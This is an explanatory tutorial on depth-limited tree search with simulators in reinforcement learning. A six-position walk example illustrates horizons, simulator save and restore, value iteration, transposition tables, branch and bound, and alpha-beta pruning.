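# Depth-limited tree search with a simulator: how bounded lookahead produces a policy

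## The decision problem, the simulator and the two horizons

Depth-limited tree search chooses actions one at a time using a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. From the current state, a planner using this method tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, scores the states where the sequences end, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then searches again from scratch at the next state.

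Game playing and control engineering both use variants of the idea. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, relate their version to classical lookahead search and to receding-horizon control, in which a controller plans some distance ahead, acts once and then replans. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) point out in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that the Go program AlphaGo and its successors query a simulator during both training and play.

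A policy is anything that maps a state to an action, so a planner is a policy. Kearns and colleagues describe their planner as a policy that "may need to perform some nontrivial computation at each state". Mhammedi and colleagues call a policy non-executable if it needs simulator calls before it can act, because it cannot run where the simulator is unavailable.

### A walk along six positions

A very small problem shows most of what can go right or wrong with this method. A walker starts at position 2 on a line of six positions numbered 0 to 5, and at each step it moves one position left or right. Entering position 0 ends the episode with a reward of 3, and entering position 5 ends it with a reward of 10. If the walker has reached neither end after four steps, the episode ends with no reward. If two actions look equally good, the walker goes right. Moves are deterministic and rewards are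 not discounted.

With two choices at each of four steps, there are sixteen possible action sequences. Two of them (right three times, then anything) collect the 10, six collect the 3, and the other eight run out of steps before collecting either. A person can see at once that the walker should go right, but a planner has to work this out using the simulator and can fail to do so.

### States, rewards and values

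The standard mathematical form for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the version with a fixed number of steps as

$$M = (S, A, H, P, r)$$

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, P the transition probabilities (for each state and action, how likely each next state is) and r the reward for each action in each state. In the walk, P puts probability 1 on the neighbouring position, and r is zero except on the moves that enter 0 or 5. The word "Markov" carries a condition: the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. That condition will matter for the clock.

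A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state and, with a time limit, for each number of steps left:

$$a = \pi(s, n), \qquad n = H - t$$

Here t counts the steps already taken and n the steps remaining. Policies may also randomise, but in an MDP at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state at every step, so a planner can output a single action without losing value.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. With a discount factor γ, a number up to 1, a reward received on the k-th step ahead counts γ to the power k−1 times its face value:

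$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k$$

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode can go on forever. With a fixed time limit the sum is finite anyway, so γ = 1 works. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) notes that people often keep γ below 1 even then, to favour early rewards.

The choice of γ is part of the problem, and it can change which action is best. From position 2 the walker reaches the 3 on the second step and the 10 on the third, so the two plans are worth 3γ and 10γ². The second plan is better whenever γ exceeds 0.3. At γ = 0.2 the plans are worth 0.6 and 0.4, so going left, toward the 3, is best.

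Both prizes in the walk are terminal rewards, meaning that they arrive only when the episode ends. If the episode ends on step K with terminal reward R, and nothing else pays, the return collapses to one term:

$$G = \gamma^{K-1} R$$

In chess and Go, the reward is zero until the game ends in a win or a loss. This is awkward for a planner, because a search that stops before the end of the game finds only zero rewards.

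The value of a state is the expected return from it under a stated policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s, n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s, n, \pi\,\right]$$

The action value is the expected return from taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards. If s′ is the next state,

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a, n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s', n-1)\,\right]$$

The value of a state or action depends on the policy followed afterwards. Suppose the walker flips a fair coin at every step. Each of the sixteen sequences is then equally likely, and the start is worth (6 × 3 + 2 × 10) / 16 = 2.375. Going left first and then flipping coins is worth 1.875, while going right first and then flipping coins is worth 2.875. Under an optimal policy, the same two action values are 3 and 10. Coin flipping ranks the actions correctly, but the gap between their values is 1 instead of 7. V\* and Q\* are the values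 under an optimal policy, and V\* is the largest Q\* over the available actions.

### Two horizons

The problem horizon H is the number of steps after which an episode ends. It is part of the problem, like the 3 and the 10. The search horizon d is the number of steps the planner looks ahead from the current state. Whoever runs the planner chooses d, usually based on how much computing time a move may take.

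In the walk, cutting H from 4 to 2 changes the task. The agent can't reach position 5 in two steps, so the best return falls from 10 to 3. Cutting d from 4 to 2 leaves the task unchanged, but the search no longer reaches the reward of 10, which is three steps to the right.

The number of steps remaining falls by one with every move, while d usually stays fixed. With d = 3, the search at the walker's first move stops one step before the end of the episode. From the second move on, it covers all the remaining steps.

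A discount factor γ below 1 sets a softer limit on how far ahead rewards matter. Chen and colleagues use 1/(1−γ) as its rough length, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. At that discount, a reward's weight halves with about every 69 steps of delay, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its undiscounted value. If the discount is part of the objective, this limit is also a property of the problem.

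H means different things in different papers. Chen and colleagues write H for the length of the episode. Kearns and colleagues study discounted problems with no built-in end and write H for the depth of their lookahead tree, which they compute from γ and the accuracy they want. That depth is a setting of the planner, written d here.

### The simulator, call by call

A planner accesses the problem only through a few function calls. Software packages provide most of these calls, under different names.

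**Legal actions.** The planner first needs the list of moves available at a state. OpenSpiel, a library of games for research, has a call for this, which its documentation shows returning the integers 0 to 8 for the nine squares at the opening of tic-tac-toe. Other packages attach one fixed set of actions to the whole environment, and the size of that set makes a large difference to a search. According to the *C++ Interface* manual for the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used Atari emulator, the "legal" set holds all 18 joystick actions for nearly every game, including duplicates and actions with no effect, while a separate "minimal" set holds only those that do something. Looking three steps ahead gives 5,832 sequences with 18 actions and 216 with a minimal set of six.

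In the formal description, the **step** call takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Most software instead keeps the current state inside the environment object, so the call takes only the action. Gymnasium, the most common library for reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), does this in its basic class, *Env*. To simulate from a state of its choosing, a planner must therefore put the environment into that state and then call step. Gymnasium's step also returns an observation, which may be only part of the state. For example, a screen image from a game can leave out how fast the ball is moving.

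The same call returns the reward and whether the episode is over. The Atari interface instead uses one call to act and get the reward, and another to check whether the episode is over. Gymnasium has two flags for the end of an episode. "Terminated" means the task itself has ended, and "truncated" means something outside the task cut the simulation off, typically a time limit added for convenience.

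After termination, future reward is exactly zero, but after truncation zero is only a guess, since rewards might well have followed. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that a single "done" flag used to cover both cases and that most users treated them alike. In July 2022, the library's maintainers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and found that one handled the distinction correctly. The walk's four-step limit is part of its rules, so running out of time counts as termination. The planner must not step the simulator past the end of an episode, because Gymnasium's documentation gives the results of such calls as undefined.

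**Save and restore.** To compare two actions from one state, the planner has to try the first, return to that state, and try the second. OpenSpiel has a clone call that makes an independent copy of the state. In the documentation's example, a program takes the centre square, clones the game and plays a corner in the clone, so the original has one move in its history and the clone has two. Another call, child, copies the state and applies an action to the copy in one call, leaving the original unchanged.

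Many environments have no method for returning to an arbitrary state. The main methods of Gymnasium's environment class are step, reset, render and close, and reset only goes back to an initial state. The Julia package CommonRLInterface allows for such gaps. Its *Optional Interface* describes functions that are optional, and an algorithm can check in code whether the author of an environment supplied them.

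A save can also be incomplete, which is worse than no save at all because nothing visibly breaks. *Atari Environments*, a documentation page for one emulator wrapper, warns that the wrapper's ordinary clone call leaves out the system state and that restoring from it "will not give an identical environment"; a separate call copies everything. The ordinary call can include the random number generator, but does not by default. A 2019 code note by the GitHub user christopherhesse points out that time limits are often kept in code wrapped around the emulator, so saving the emulator does not save their counter. The note also reports that saving and restoring at every step makes most emulated systems 10 to 50 per cent slower and the Atari 2600 60 times slower.

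In the walk, suppose the planner saves position 2 with four steps left, but the save omits the step counter. The planner moves left twice and collects 3. When it restores position 2, the counter is still at two steps left. It then tries to move right three times, but time runs out at position 4 with no reward. The planner therefore values left at 3 and right at 0, and moves left, even though every call worked as documented.

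**Steps remaining.** The state should include the number of steps left because the best move can depend on it. At position 2 with four steps left, the best move is right. If the walker goes right and then back, it returns to position 2 with two steps left, which is too few to reach the 10, so the best move is left. No rule based on position alone gets both cases right.

Pardo and colleagues prove the same point with a smaller problem. An agent in state A may stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it can't leave B and receives −1 on every later step. In an episode of T steps, the best policy is to wait T−1 steps and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can't do this, and its best policy is never to jump. The paper describes this as a failure of the Markov condition, because states that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent. The Farama Foundation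 draws the same conclusion for tasks with a built-in limit and supplies a wrapper that adds the current time step to the observation. Elapsed time is enough if the limit is fixed.

### Three kinds of access

How much a planner can do with these calls depends on what stands behind them. The most generous arrangement is a full table of transition probabilities. The planner can then compute exact averages over chance and needs no samples. It can also work backwards from the end of the episode. With no steps left every unfinished state is worth 0, and for each larger n

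$$V^{*}(s, n) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\left[\,r + \gamma V^{*}(s', n-1)\,\right]$$

where an episode that has ended contributes nothing further. Applied to the walk, this gives the best achievable return and the best move for every position and every number of steps remaining:

| Steps remaining | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, left | 0, right | 0, right | 10, right |
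| 2 | 3, left | 3, left | 10, right | 10, right |
| 3 | 3, right | 10, right | 10, right | 10, right |
| 4 | 10, right | 10, right | 10, right | 10, right |

Some entries are marked "right" only because of the tie rule. With three steps left at position 1, for example, the walker gets the same 3 whether it takes it immediately or steps right first and comes back.

This calculation handles each pair of position and clock once, however many action sequences lead there, but it needs a problem small enough to write down. With N states, reading the probabilities can take on the order of N² operations, as Kearns and colleagues note, and storing a policy takes space on the order of N. Some software lets a planner average exactly at the states it visits without a table of all the others. OpenSpiel, for example, has a call that lists the possible outcomes at a chance event with their probabilities,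 according to its *Core API Reference*.

A generative model gives less information than the full table. Kearns and colleagues define it as a randomised algorithm that takes any state-action pair (s, a) and outputs the reward and a next state drawn at random from the transition probabilities for that pair. It doesn't output the probabilities themselves, so the planner can only estimate them, or any average it needs, by calling the model many times on the same pair. Anyone who has the full table can build a generative model by sampling from it. In the walk, where nothing is random, one call per pair gives the exact reward and next state, so eight calls cover the four unfinished positions. For a problem with a time limit whose rules change over time, Chen and colleagues have the caller specify the step as well as the state and action.

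The word "any" in the definition does a lot of work. A program that can start wherever it likes never has to find its way to an informative state, so the problem of exploration disappears. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, analyse the plainest way of using this freedom: call the model N times on every pair, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of calls that guarantees a policy within ε of optimal at every state is, up to constants and logarithms,

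$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

and no method does better in general when ε is at most 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 that comes to the order of 100,000 calls per pair. The count still grows with the number of states, because the method prepares an answer for all of them. A lookahead planner wants an answer for one state at a time, and Kearns and colleagues exploit this to remove the dependence on the number of states, in exchange for a cost that grows exponentially with depth.

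In a large problem, it is also hard to provide a simulator that can start from any state. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) observes that a program may not even know which states exist or are plausible. Most simulators can return to states that have already come up, if the program saves the simulator's state as it goes. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, call this a local simulator and the generative model a global one, and they rank the local one as weaker. The difference can matter for learning a policy that must cover the whole problem, but it hardly matters for lookahead, because the tree grows outward from the current state and every state in it is one that the simulator has just produced.

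With the most limited simulator access, the planner can only reset to the start of an episode and step forward. Suppose the walker has gone right once, to position 3, and the planner has to compare left and right from there. Trying left moves the walker to position 2, and the planner can get back to position 3 only by resetting and going right again. It has to replay from the start for every sequence it examines.

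For the whole walk, a planner that can save and restore needs 22 step calls to find out how every sequence ends, one for each branch of the tree. A planner that can only restart has to play 12 separate episodes with 45 steps among them. That is merely a factor of two, but the gap widens with depth, and it widens much faster when the current state lies deep in an episode. With A actions, a search d steps deep from a state t steps into the episode costs

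$$A + A^2 + \dots + A^d \ \text{ steps with saving}, \qquad (t+d)\,A^d \ \text{ steps with replay}$$

if no branch ends early. With four actions, three steps of lookahead and a hundred steps already played, that is 84 against 6,592. Nearly all of the extra work goes into repeating the same hundred steps.

Replay also assumes that the same actions lead to the same state. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, point out that this is true of the Atari games used to evaluate several well-known learning systems, which are deterministic after the first state, one of only 30 possibilities. When transitions are random, exact replay quickly becomes unlikely. If each step goes as before with probability 0.9, ten steps repeat exactly only about 35 per cent of the time. Resetting the random number generator to the same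 seed, which Gymnasium's reset call allows, makes the replay exact again. But every replay then uses the same random numbers, so a planner that needs to average over different outcomes gets the same outcome each time.

Sometimes the planner lacks even a spare copy of the environment to replay in, and the episodes it restarts are the real ones. It can still search, provided it may play many episodes before its performance counts. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm settles the first action over a batch of episodes, then replays that action at the start of every later episode while it settles the second, and so on to the end. In the worst case nothing clever helps. They show that for episodes of length T, some deterministic problem forces any learner to spend at least

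$$T\left(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1\right)$$

steps before it has an even chance of returning an optimal policy, because a single sequence out of A^T may be the only one that pays. For two actions and four steps that is 28 steps of play. For two actions and forty steps it is about 22 trillion.

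## Exhaustive search to a fixed depth

A planner that can save and restore states can work through every action sequence one branch at a time. Textbooks call the simplest version forward search, and it fits in a short recursive function. For deterministic transitions it looks like this:

```
search(state, depth):
    if the episode has ended at state:
        return 0, no action
    if depth = 0:
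        return leaf_estimate(state), no action
    best_value = −infinity
    for each action in legal_actions(state):
        next_state, reward = step(copy of state, action)
        future, _ = search(next_state, depth − 1)
        value = reward + γ × future
        if value > best_value:
            best_value, best_action = value, action
    return best_value, best_action

policy(state):
    value, action = search(state, d)
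    return action
```

The first two tests find the leaves. If the episode has ended, nothing more can arrive, so the score is exactly 0. If the search has used up its depth, the leaf estimate stands in for everything that might follow, and for now that estimate is 0. At any other state the function tries each action on a copy, calls itself on the result with one level less to go, adds the reward on the way and keeps the largest total. This last step is the backup. (Where moves have random outcomes, it averages over them before taking the maximum.)

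It matters that the test for a finished episode comes first. *Search Algorithms*, an appendix to a 2022 MIT textbook, merges the two tests into one, which works only if the leaf estimate returns 0 at every state with no available actions. An estimate of 4 points for a finished game would add a reward that the player can never receive. Because the inequality near the end of the loop is strict, the search keeps the first of several equally good actions, so listing "right" before "left" makes the walker go right when the two are tied.

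With d = 3, the search from position 2 reaches seven leaves:

| Moves | Position at the leaf | Why the search stops | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | episode over | 3 |
| left, right, left | 1 | depth reached | 0 |
| left, right, right | 3 | depth reached | 0 |
| right, left, left | 1 | depth reached | 0 |
| right, left, right | 3 | depth reached | 0 |
| right, right, left | 3 | depth reached | 0 |
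| right, right, right | 5 | episode over | 10 |

Backing up values from the bottom of the tree gives left a score of 3, from going left again, and right a score of 10, from going right twice more. The walker therefore goes right. Two of the zeros are too low, because a walker at position 1 with one step remaining could still collect the 3. Correcting them would not change the choice here, since 10 is greater than 3.

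With save and restore, the search takes 12 simulator steps: two from the start, four from the positions after one move, and six from the three unfinished positions after two moves. Replaying every sequence from the start instead takes 20 steps, in one run of two steps and six runs of three. The walker then searches again at position 3, which takes another 12 steps, and at position 4 with two moves left, which takes 4 more. The whole episode of three moves takes 28 simulator steps.

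### A policy without a table

The last three lines of this code define a complete policy without listing an action for each state, because the function returns an action for any state the simulator can start from. In *Online Planning*, a chapter of the same textbook, the policy is a single line of code that calls the search and returns its action. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly defines the policy mathematically, with the action at every state being the first action of an optimal solution to an h-step problem that starts there.

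The previous section's table for the walk has 16 entries. During an episode the planner computes only the three it needs. In a large problem this difference determines whether planning is possible, because the states reachable from the current one are often a tiny fraction of all states. But the planner has to search at every move, and search again if the same state comes up in a later episode.

The search defines a policy in the strict sense only if its choice of move depends on the state alone. With a fixed depth and a fixed order of actions, the same state always gives the same move. The move may vary if the program stops when its time runs out, because a busy computer searches less in that time, or if the program reuses results from its previous search.

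### Why a deep enough search is optimal

If the search horizon is at least as long as the number of steps remaining, the lookahead policy is optimal. The proof is by induction on the steps remaining. Write $V_d(s,n)$ for the value that the search returns at state s with n steps remaining. The claim is that

$$V_d(s,n) = V^{*}(s,n) \quad \text{whenever } d \ge n$$

and that the action returned with it is an optimal one.

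With n = 0 the episode is over. The search returns 0, which is the true value.

Now suppose the claim holds for n − 1 steps, and take an unfinished state with n steps remaining and d ≥ n. The search scores an action a, leading to s′, as

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V_{d-1}(s', n-1)$$

If the move ends the episode, the second term is 0. Otherwise d − 1 is at least n − 1, so the supposition applies and the term equals γV\*(s′, n−1). Either way, the score equals Q\*(s, a, n), the best return available after taking a. The search takes the largest score, which is V\*(s, n), and returns an action that attains it.

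This shows that one decision is optimal, but the policy runs a new search at each state, so we must also show that the decisions are optimal together. After the first move, n − 1 steps remain and d still covers them, so the next search also picks an optimal action, and so on to the end. The return of the whole episode is the first reward plus the discounted return of the rest, so if the rest attains V\*(s′, n−1), the whole attains V\*(s, n). Two searches may break a tie differently, but tied actions lead to the same return.

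When d ≥ n, every branch reaches the end of the episode within the search depth, so the proof doesn't use the leaf estimate, and the planner plays optimally however bad that estimate is. The proof does require the simulator to match the real problem, including its step counter. If a saved state lost the counter, the recursion would compute the best return for a different problem.

In the walk, the policy with d = 4 is optimal from the first move. With d = 3, it is guaranteed to be optimal only from the second move, but the first move is also right because the 10 lies within three steps.

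### The search as value iteration

Value iteration is the backward calculation from the previous section, started from any guess v₀ at the states' values and repeated in rounds:

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma v_k(s') \,\right]$$

with ended states fixed at 0. The method belongs to dynamic programming, the family of backward calculations that Richard Bellman popularised in the 1950s and 1960s, as Shimkin (2011), in *Dynamic Programming*, recounts.

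The right-hand side is the same operation as the backup in the search. If v₀ is the leaf estimate, a search of depth 0 returns v₀(s). A search of depth k + 1 takes the maximum over actions of the reward plus the value returned by a search of depth k, so if the shallower search returns $v_k$, the deeper one returns $v_{k+1}$. A search of depth d therefore returns the same root value as d rounds of value iteration.

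If v₀ is zero everywhere, three rounds on the walk reproduce the first three rows of the previous section's table, one row per round. Setting a leaf's value to zero is equivalent to ending the episode there, so a depth-3 search solves a three-step walk exactly, however long the real walk is.

The same identity describes the decision at the root:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma v_{d-1}(s') \,\right]$$

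This choice looks one step ahead, using values that d − 1 rounds have already improved. At the start of the walk, the planner compares $v_2$ at position 1, which is 3, with $v_2$ at position 3, which is 10. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the tree search produces both the value after d rounds at the root and the values after d − 1 rounds at the root's children.

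Control engineers use the same decomposition with costs in place of rewards. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ℓ-step lookahead as one-step lookahead on the optimal costs of a problem with ℓ − 1 stages. For linear systems with quadratic costs, it interprets the last round geometrically as one step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by following the tangent at the current guess. The earlier rounds supply the guess, and the Newton step gives the true cost of the lookahead policy. Newton's method roughly squares the error near a solution, so the policy can be much closer to optimal than the estimates that produced it.

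The two procedures compute the same value at the root, but value iteration updates every state in every round, while the tree search visits only the states reachable from the root within d steps. The search takes time exponential in d.

### What the search costs

With $b$ actions at every state, the last level of a tree of depth $d$ has $b^d$ branches, which is most of the branches in the tree. With 35 actions, the last level holds about 97 per cent of them, so the search takes about $b^d$ simulator steps.

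A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's move separately, that gives 42,875 sequences of three moves, 1.8 billion of six, and about 79 trillion of nine. A computer 35 times faster can search only one move deeper in the same time.

Memory is a smaller problem because the recursion follows one branch at a time and stores only the states along that branch. A search 20 levels deep therefore stores about 20 states. Planners that expand a whole layer at once on a graphics processor use more memory to run faster.

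Because $b^d$ grows so fast, most of the engineering effort goes into skipping parts of the tree. The next three methods do this without changing the value at the root, and they can change the planner's choice only among tied actions.

### Merging repeated states

Different action sequences often lead to the same state. In the walk, "left, right" and "right, left" both return to position 2 after two moves, so the plain search explores the moves from there twice. A planner can store each result in a table and look it up the second time. Game programmers call such a repeat a transposition and the table a transposition table. In the depth-3 search, this saves two of the 12 steps.

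The saving grows quickly with depth. On a longer line where neither end can be reached, there are more than a million sequences of 20 moves but only 21 possible final positions. The plain search takes 2,097,150 simulator steps, and the merged search takes 420.

Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, achieve the same reduction in computation with two passes. The forward pass lists the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on up to the search horizon, with one layer for each step. The backward pass computes values from the last layer to the first. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of reachable states, summed over the layers, multiplied by the number of actions and the largest number of successors a state can have.

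The table must record the remaining depth along with the state. Suppose a planner stores results by position alone and tries left first. While exploring the left branch, it reaches position 3 at the depth limit and stores a 0 for it. Later it tries right from the start, arrives at position 3 with two levels still to search, and uses the stored 0. Left scores 3 and right scores 0, so the walker goes left. The code in *Search Algorithms* avoids this by looking up results by both remaining depth and state.

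In *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) analyse whether a search that samples the tree should merge copies of a state across depths. Their main algorithm merges only copies at the same depth, which rules out loops because every move leads to a deeper level. A variant with one entry per state shares more information, but it can mix values for different numbers of remaining steps, and the resulting bias need not vanish with more simulations. The values differ little between depths when the leaf estimates are nearly right, the depths are close together, or many discounted steps remain below all of them.

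In a discounted problem with no time limit, the true value of a state doesn't depend on when the agent reaches it. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Leurent and Maillard, 2020) merges all copies of a state in that setting. The resulting graph can contain loops, so the method stops some calculations at a chosen accuracy, since the exact versions might never finish.

Merging repeated positions only when they occur at the same depth loses little in board games. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) found that roughly 99 per cent of transpositions in strong chess and checkers programs joined positions at the same depth.

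### Branch and bound

The second saving needs a limit on how good the unexplored part of a branch can be. If no reward exceeds $r_{max}$, and the leaf estimates respect the same limit, then a branch that has collected a discounted return of $G_k$ in its first k steps can finish with at most

$$G_k + \gamma^k \, \frac{r_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The planner can skip the rest of a branch if it has already found a sequence that returns at least as much as the branch possibly could. For example, if rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.5, everything after the second step is worth at most 0.5. Once one sequence has returned 1.5, the planner can drop any other that starts with two zero rewards. Without a discount, the number of steps left in the search limits what a branch can still add, since each step adds at most $r_{max}$.

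In the walk, an episode gives a single reward of at most 10. A planner that tries right first finds the 10 after three simulator steps and stops there instead of using all 12, because no other branch can beat it. With the same bound, a planner that tries left first finds the 3, which doesn't rule out any branch, and reaches the 10 on the last of its 12 steps.

The usual remedy is to try actions in order of their upper bounds, highest first, and a tighter bound gives a better order. Suppose the walker's bound counts only the prizes the walker can still reach in the remaining search steps. Going left is then worth at most 3 and going right at most 10, so the planner always tries right first.

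*Online Planning* uses the example of a mountain car, an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The lower bound comes from a simple policy that always accelerates in the direction of motion, and the upper bound is the return the car would get if there were no hill. With these bounds, branch and bound visits about a third as many states as the full search. With loose bounds or an unlucky search order, it can still visit the whole tree.

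Bounds can also tell a planner where to look when it can't afford the full tree. Hren and Munos (2008), in *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems*, proposed expanding the leaf with the highest upper bound first and stopping whenever the budget runs out. Leurent and Maillard restate their guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1. After n expansions, the shortfall of the recommended action shrinks, up to lesser factors, at least as fast as

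$$n^{-\log(1/\gamma)/\log \kappa}$$

where κ is an effective number of actions, between 1 and the true number, that measures how many sequences stay close to the best one. At γ = 0.9, ten times the budget cuts this bound by a factor of about 1.4 if κ is 2, and by about 13 if κ is 1.1. Problems where mistakes show up early are therefore far easier than the count of $b^d$ suggests. Unlike the other methods here, this one gives up the promise of returning the full search's answer.

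### Alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game such as chess, the opponent chooses every second move and tries to minimize the score. The backup therefore takes the maximum at the planner's turns and the minimum at the opponent's, a procedure called minimax. Minimax allows another kind of pruning, which doesn't require knowing bounds on the rewards in advance.

Suppose the planner has found that its first move guarantees a score of 3. If the opponent has a reply to the second move that holds the score to 2, the second move is worth at most 2, and the planner can skip the other replies. Alpha-beta pruning applies this test throughout the tree. Along each branch, it tracks the score the planner can already guarantee elsewhere (alpha) and the score the opponent can already hold it to (beta), and it stops searching a position as soon as alpha reaches or exceeds beta.

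*An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (Knuth and Moore, 1975) proves that alpha-beta pruning leaves the root's value unchanged. The guarantee covers only the root. When the search leaves a position inside the tree early, it has only a bound on that position's value. A program that also merges repeated positions therefore has to store whether each score is exact.

Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, works through a small tree with two moves per position and four levels. Plain minimax examines all 16 leaves, and alpha-beta examines 8. The minimum for any tree of this shape is 7, from a formula that contributors to the Chess Programming Wiki trace to Michael Levin in 1961:

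$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The exponent is d/2 because proving that a position is worth exactly v takes two proofs, each of which branches at only half the levels. To show that the planner can get at least v, the first proof needs one good move at each of the planner's turns but must cover every reply by the opponent, which gives about $b^{d/2}$ leaves. The second proof shows that the opponent can hold the planner to v. It swaps the roles and adds about $b^{d/2}$ leaves. The two proofs share one leaf, the end of the line in which both sides play their best moves, which accounts for the −1.

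With 35 moves per position and a depth of 8, the formula gives about 3 million leaves instead of 2.25 trillion. In the best case, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. Going from depth 7 to depth 8 only doubles the number of leaves, but going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by 18.

Alpha-beta reaches its best case only if it tries the best move first wherever a cutoff is possible, but a program generally doesn't know the best move before searching. With the worst move order, alpha-beta examines every leaf. Baudet proved that when leaf values are random and independent, the effective number of moves per position grows in proportion to b / ln b, a much smaller reduction from b than in the best case, where the effective number is about the square root of b.

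Real programs come close to the best case because they can guess good moves. They search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, each time starting with the move that looked best in the previous search. The repetition adds little work because the deepest search is much larger than the others. Plaat and colleagues measured the results in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello, on 20 test positions each. At positions with a deep search below them, the first move tried caused more than 90 to 95 per cent of the cutoffs. Near the leaves, the rate fell to about 90 per cent, or 75 per cent in the Othello program.

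Merging repeated positions shrank the tree even after pruning with perfect move ordering, by a further factor of 4 in chess at depth 9 and a factor of 9 in checkers at depth 15. The gain was smaller in Othello because one move can change many squares, so the same moves in a different order seldom give the same position.

Several teams had reported that their chess programs searched trees only 1.2 to 2.2 times the size of the smallest possible one, which suggested that little improvement remained. Plaat and colleagues showed that the accepted minimum was too large. It counted the first move that produced a cutoff, even when another move, such as one starting a series of checks that leaves few legal replies, would have produced the same cutoff with a smaller tree below it. The true minimum takes too much computation to find, but their upper estimates put it well below the accepted figure. One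 technique from this work searches more thoroughly for cutoffs among positions already in the table, and it reduced the search significantly without changing its answer.

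## When the search horizon differs from the problem's horizon

A planner whose search covers all the remaining steps plays optimally. With a shorter search, the result depends on which rewards lie just inside the search horizon and which lie just outside it, and extra depth can lower the return. In the walk, with a perfect simulator and a score of 0 for every unfinished leaf, the four search horizons give:

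| Search horizon d | Best score in the first search | Moves played | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, a tie | right, right, right | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | left, left | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | right, right, right | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | right, right, right | 10 |

At d = 1, the first two searches find no reward in either direction, so the tie rule sends the walker right both times. The third search starts next to the 10 and finds it. At d = 2, the first search finds the 3, two steps to the left, but the branch "right, right" stops at position 4 with a score of 0, one step short of the 10. The walker would still go left if the reward at position 5 were 10,000 and the reward at position 0 were 0.01.

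The return of 10 at d = 1 comes from a lucky tie rule. If the rule favoured left, the walker would collect 3, and if a coin settled each tie, it would average 4.375. That average is still higher than the 3 at d = 2, because random tie-breaking sometimes leads the walker to the larger prize, whereas at d = 2 it finds the smaller prize, goes straight to it and ends the episode.

People generally expect deeper lookahead to improve decisions, as Luštrek and Bulitko (2008) remark in *Thinking Too Much*, but researchers have long known of exceptions in two-player games. For decisions made in stages under uncertainty, *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) allows for such exceptions by calling a horizon ε-sufficient if that horizon and every longer one give a policy within ε of the best. In the walk, d = 1 achieves a perfect return but is not ε-sufficient for any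 ε below 7, because d = 2 fails. The shortest sufficient horizon for these ε is 3.

### Capping the search at the steps remaining

A search can also look too far ahead. Suppose the walker is at position 2 with two steps left, and the planner searches three steps ahead with a simulator that tracks the position but not the time remaining. The search finds the 10, so the walker goes right. At position 3, with one step left, a new search finds the 10 two steps away, so the walker goes right again. Time runs out at position 4 and the return is 0. A planner that searches two steps ahead goes left twice and collects 3.

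The remedy is to search to the smaller of d and the number of steps remaining:

```
policy(state, steps_remaining):
    value, action = search(state, min(d, steps_remaining))
    return action
```

If the simulator ends the episode when time runs out, the search stops there anyway and the cap has no effect. The cap is needed when code outside the simulator enforces the time limit, or when saving and restoring a state loses the step counter.

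The search still needs the depth cap when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9 and two steps left, the uncapped search values the 10 at 8.1 and the 3 at 2.7, so the walker still heads for the 10, which it can't reach in time.

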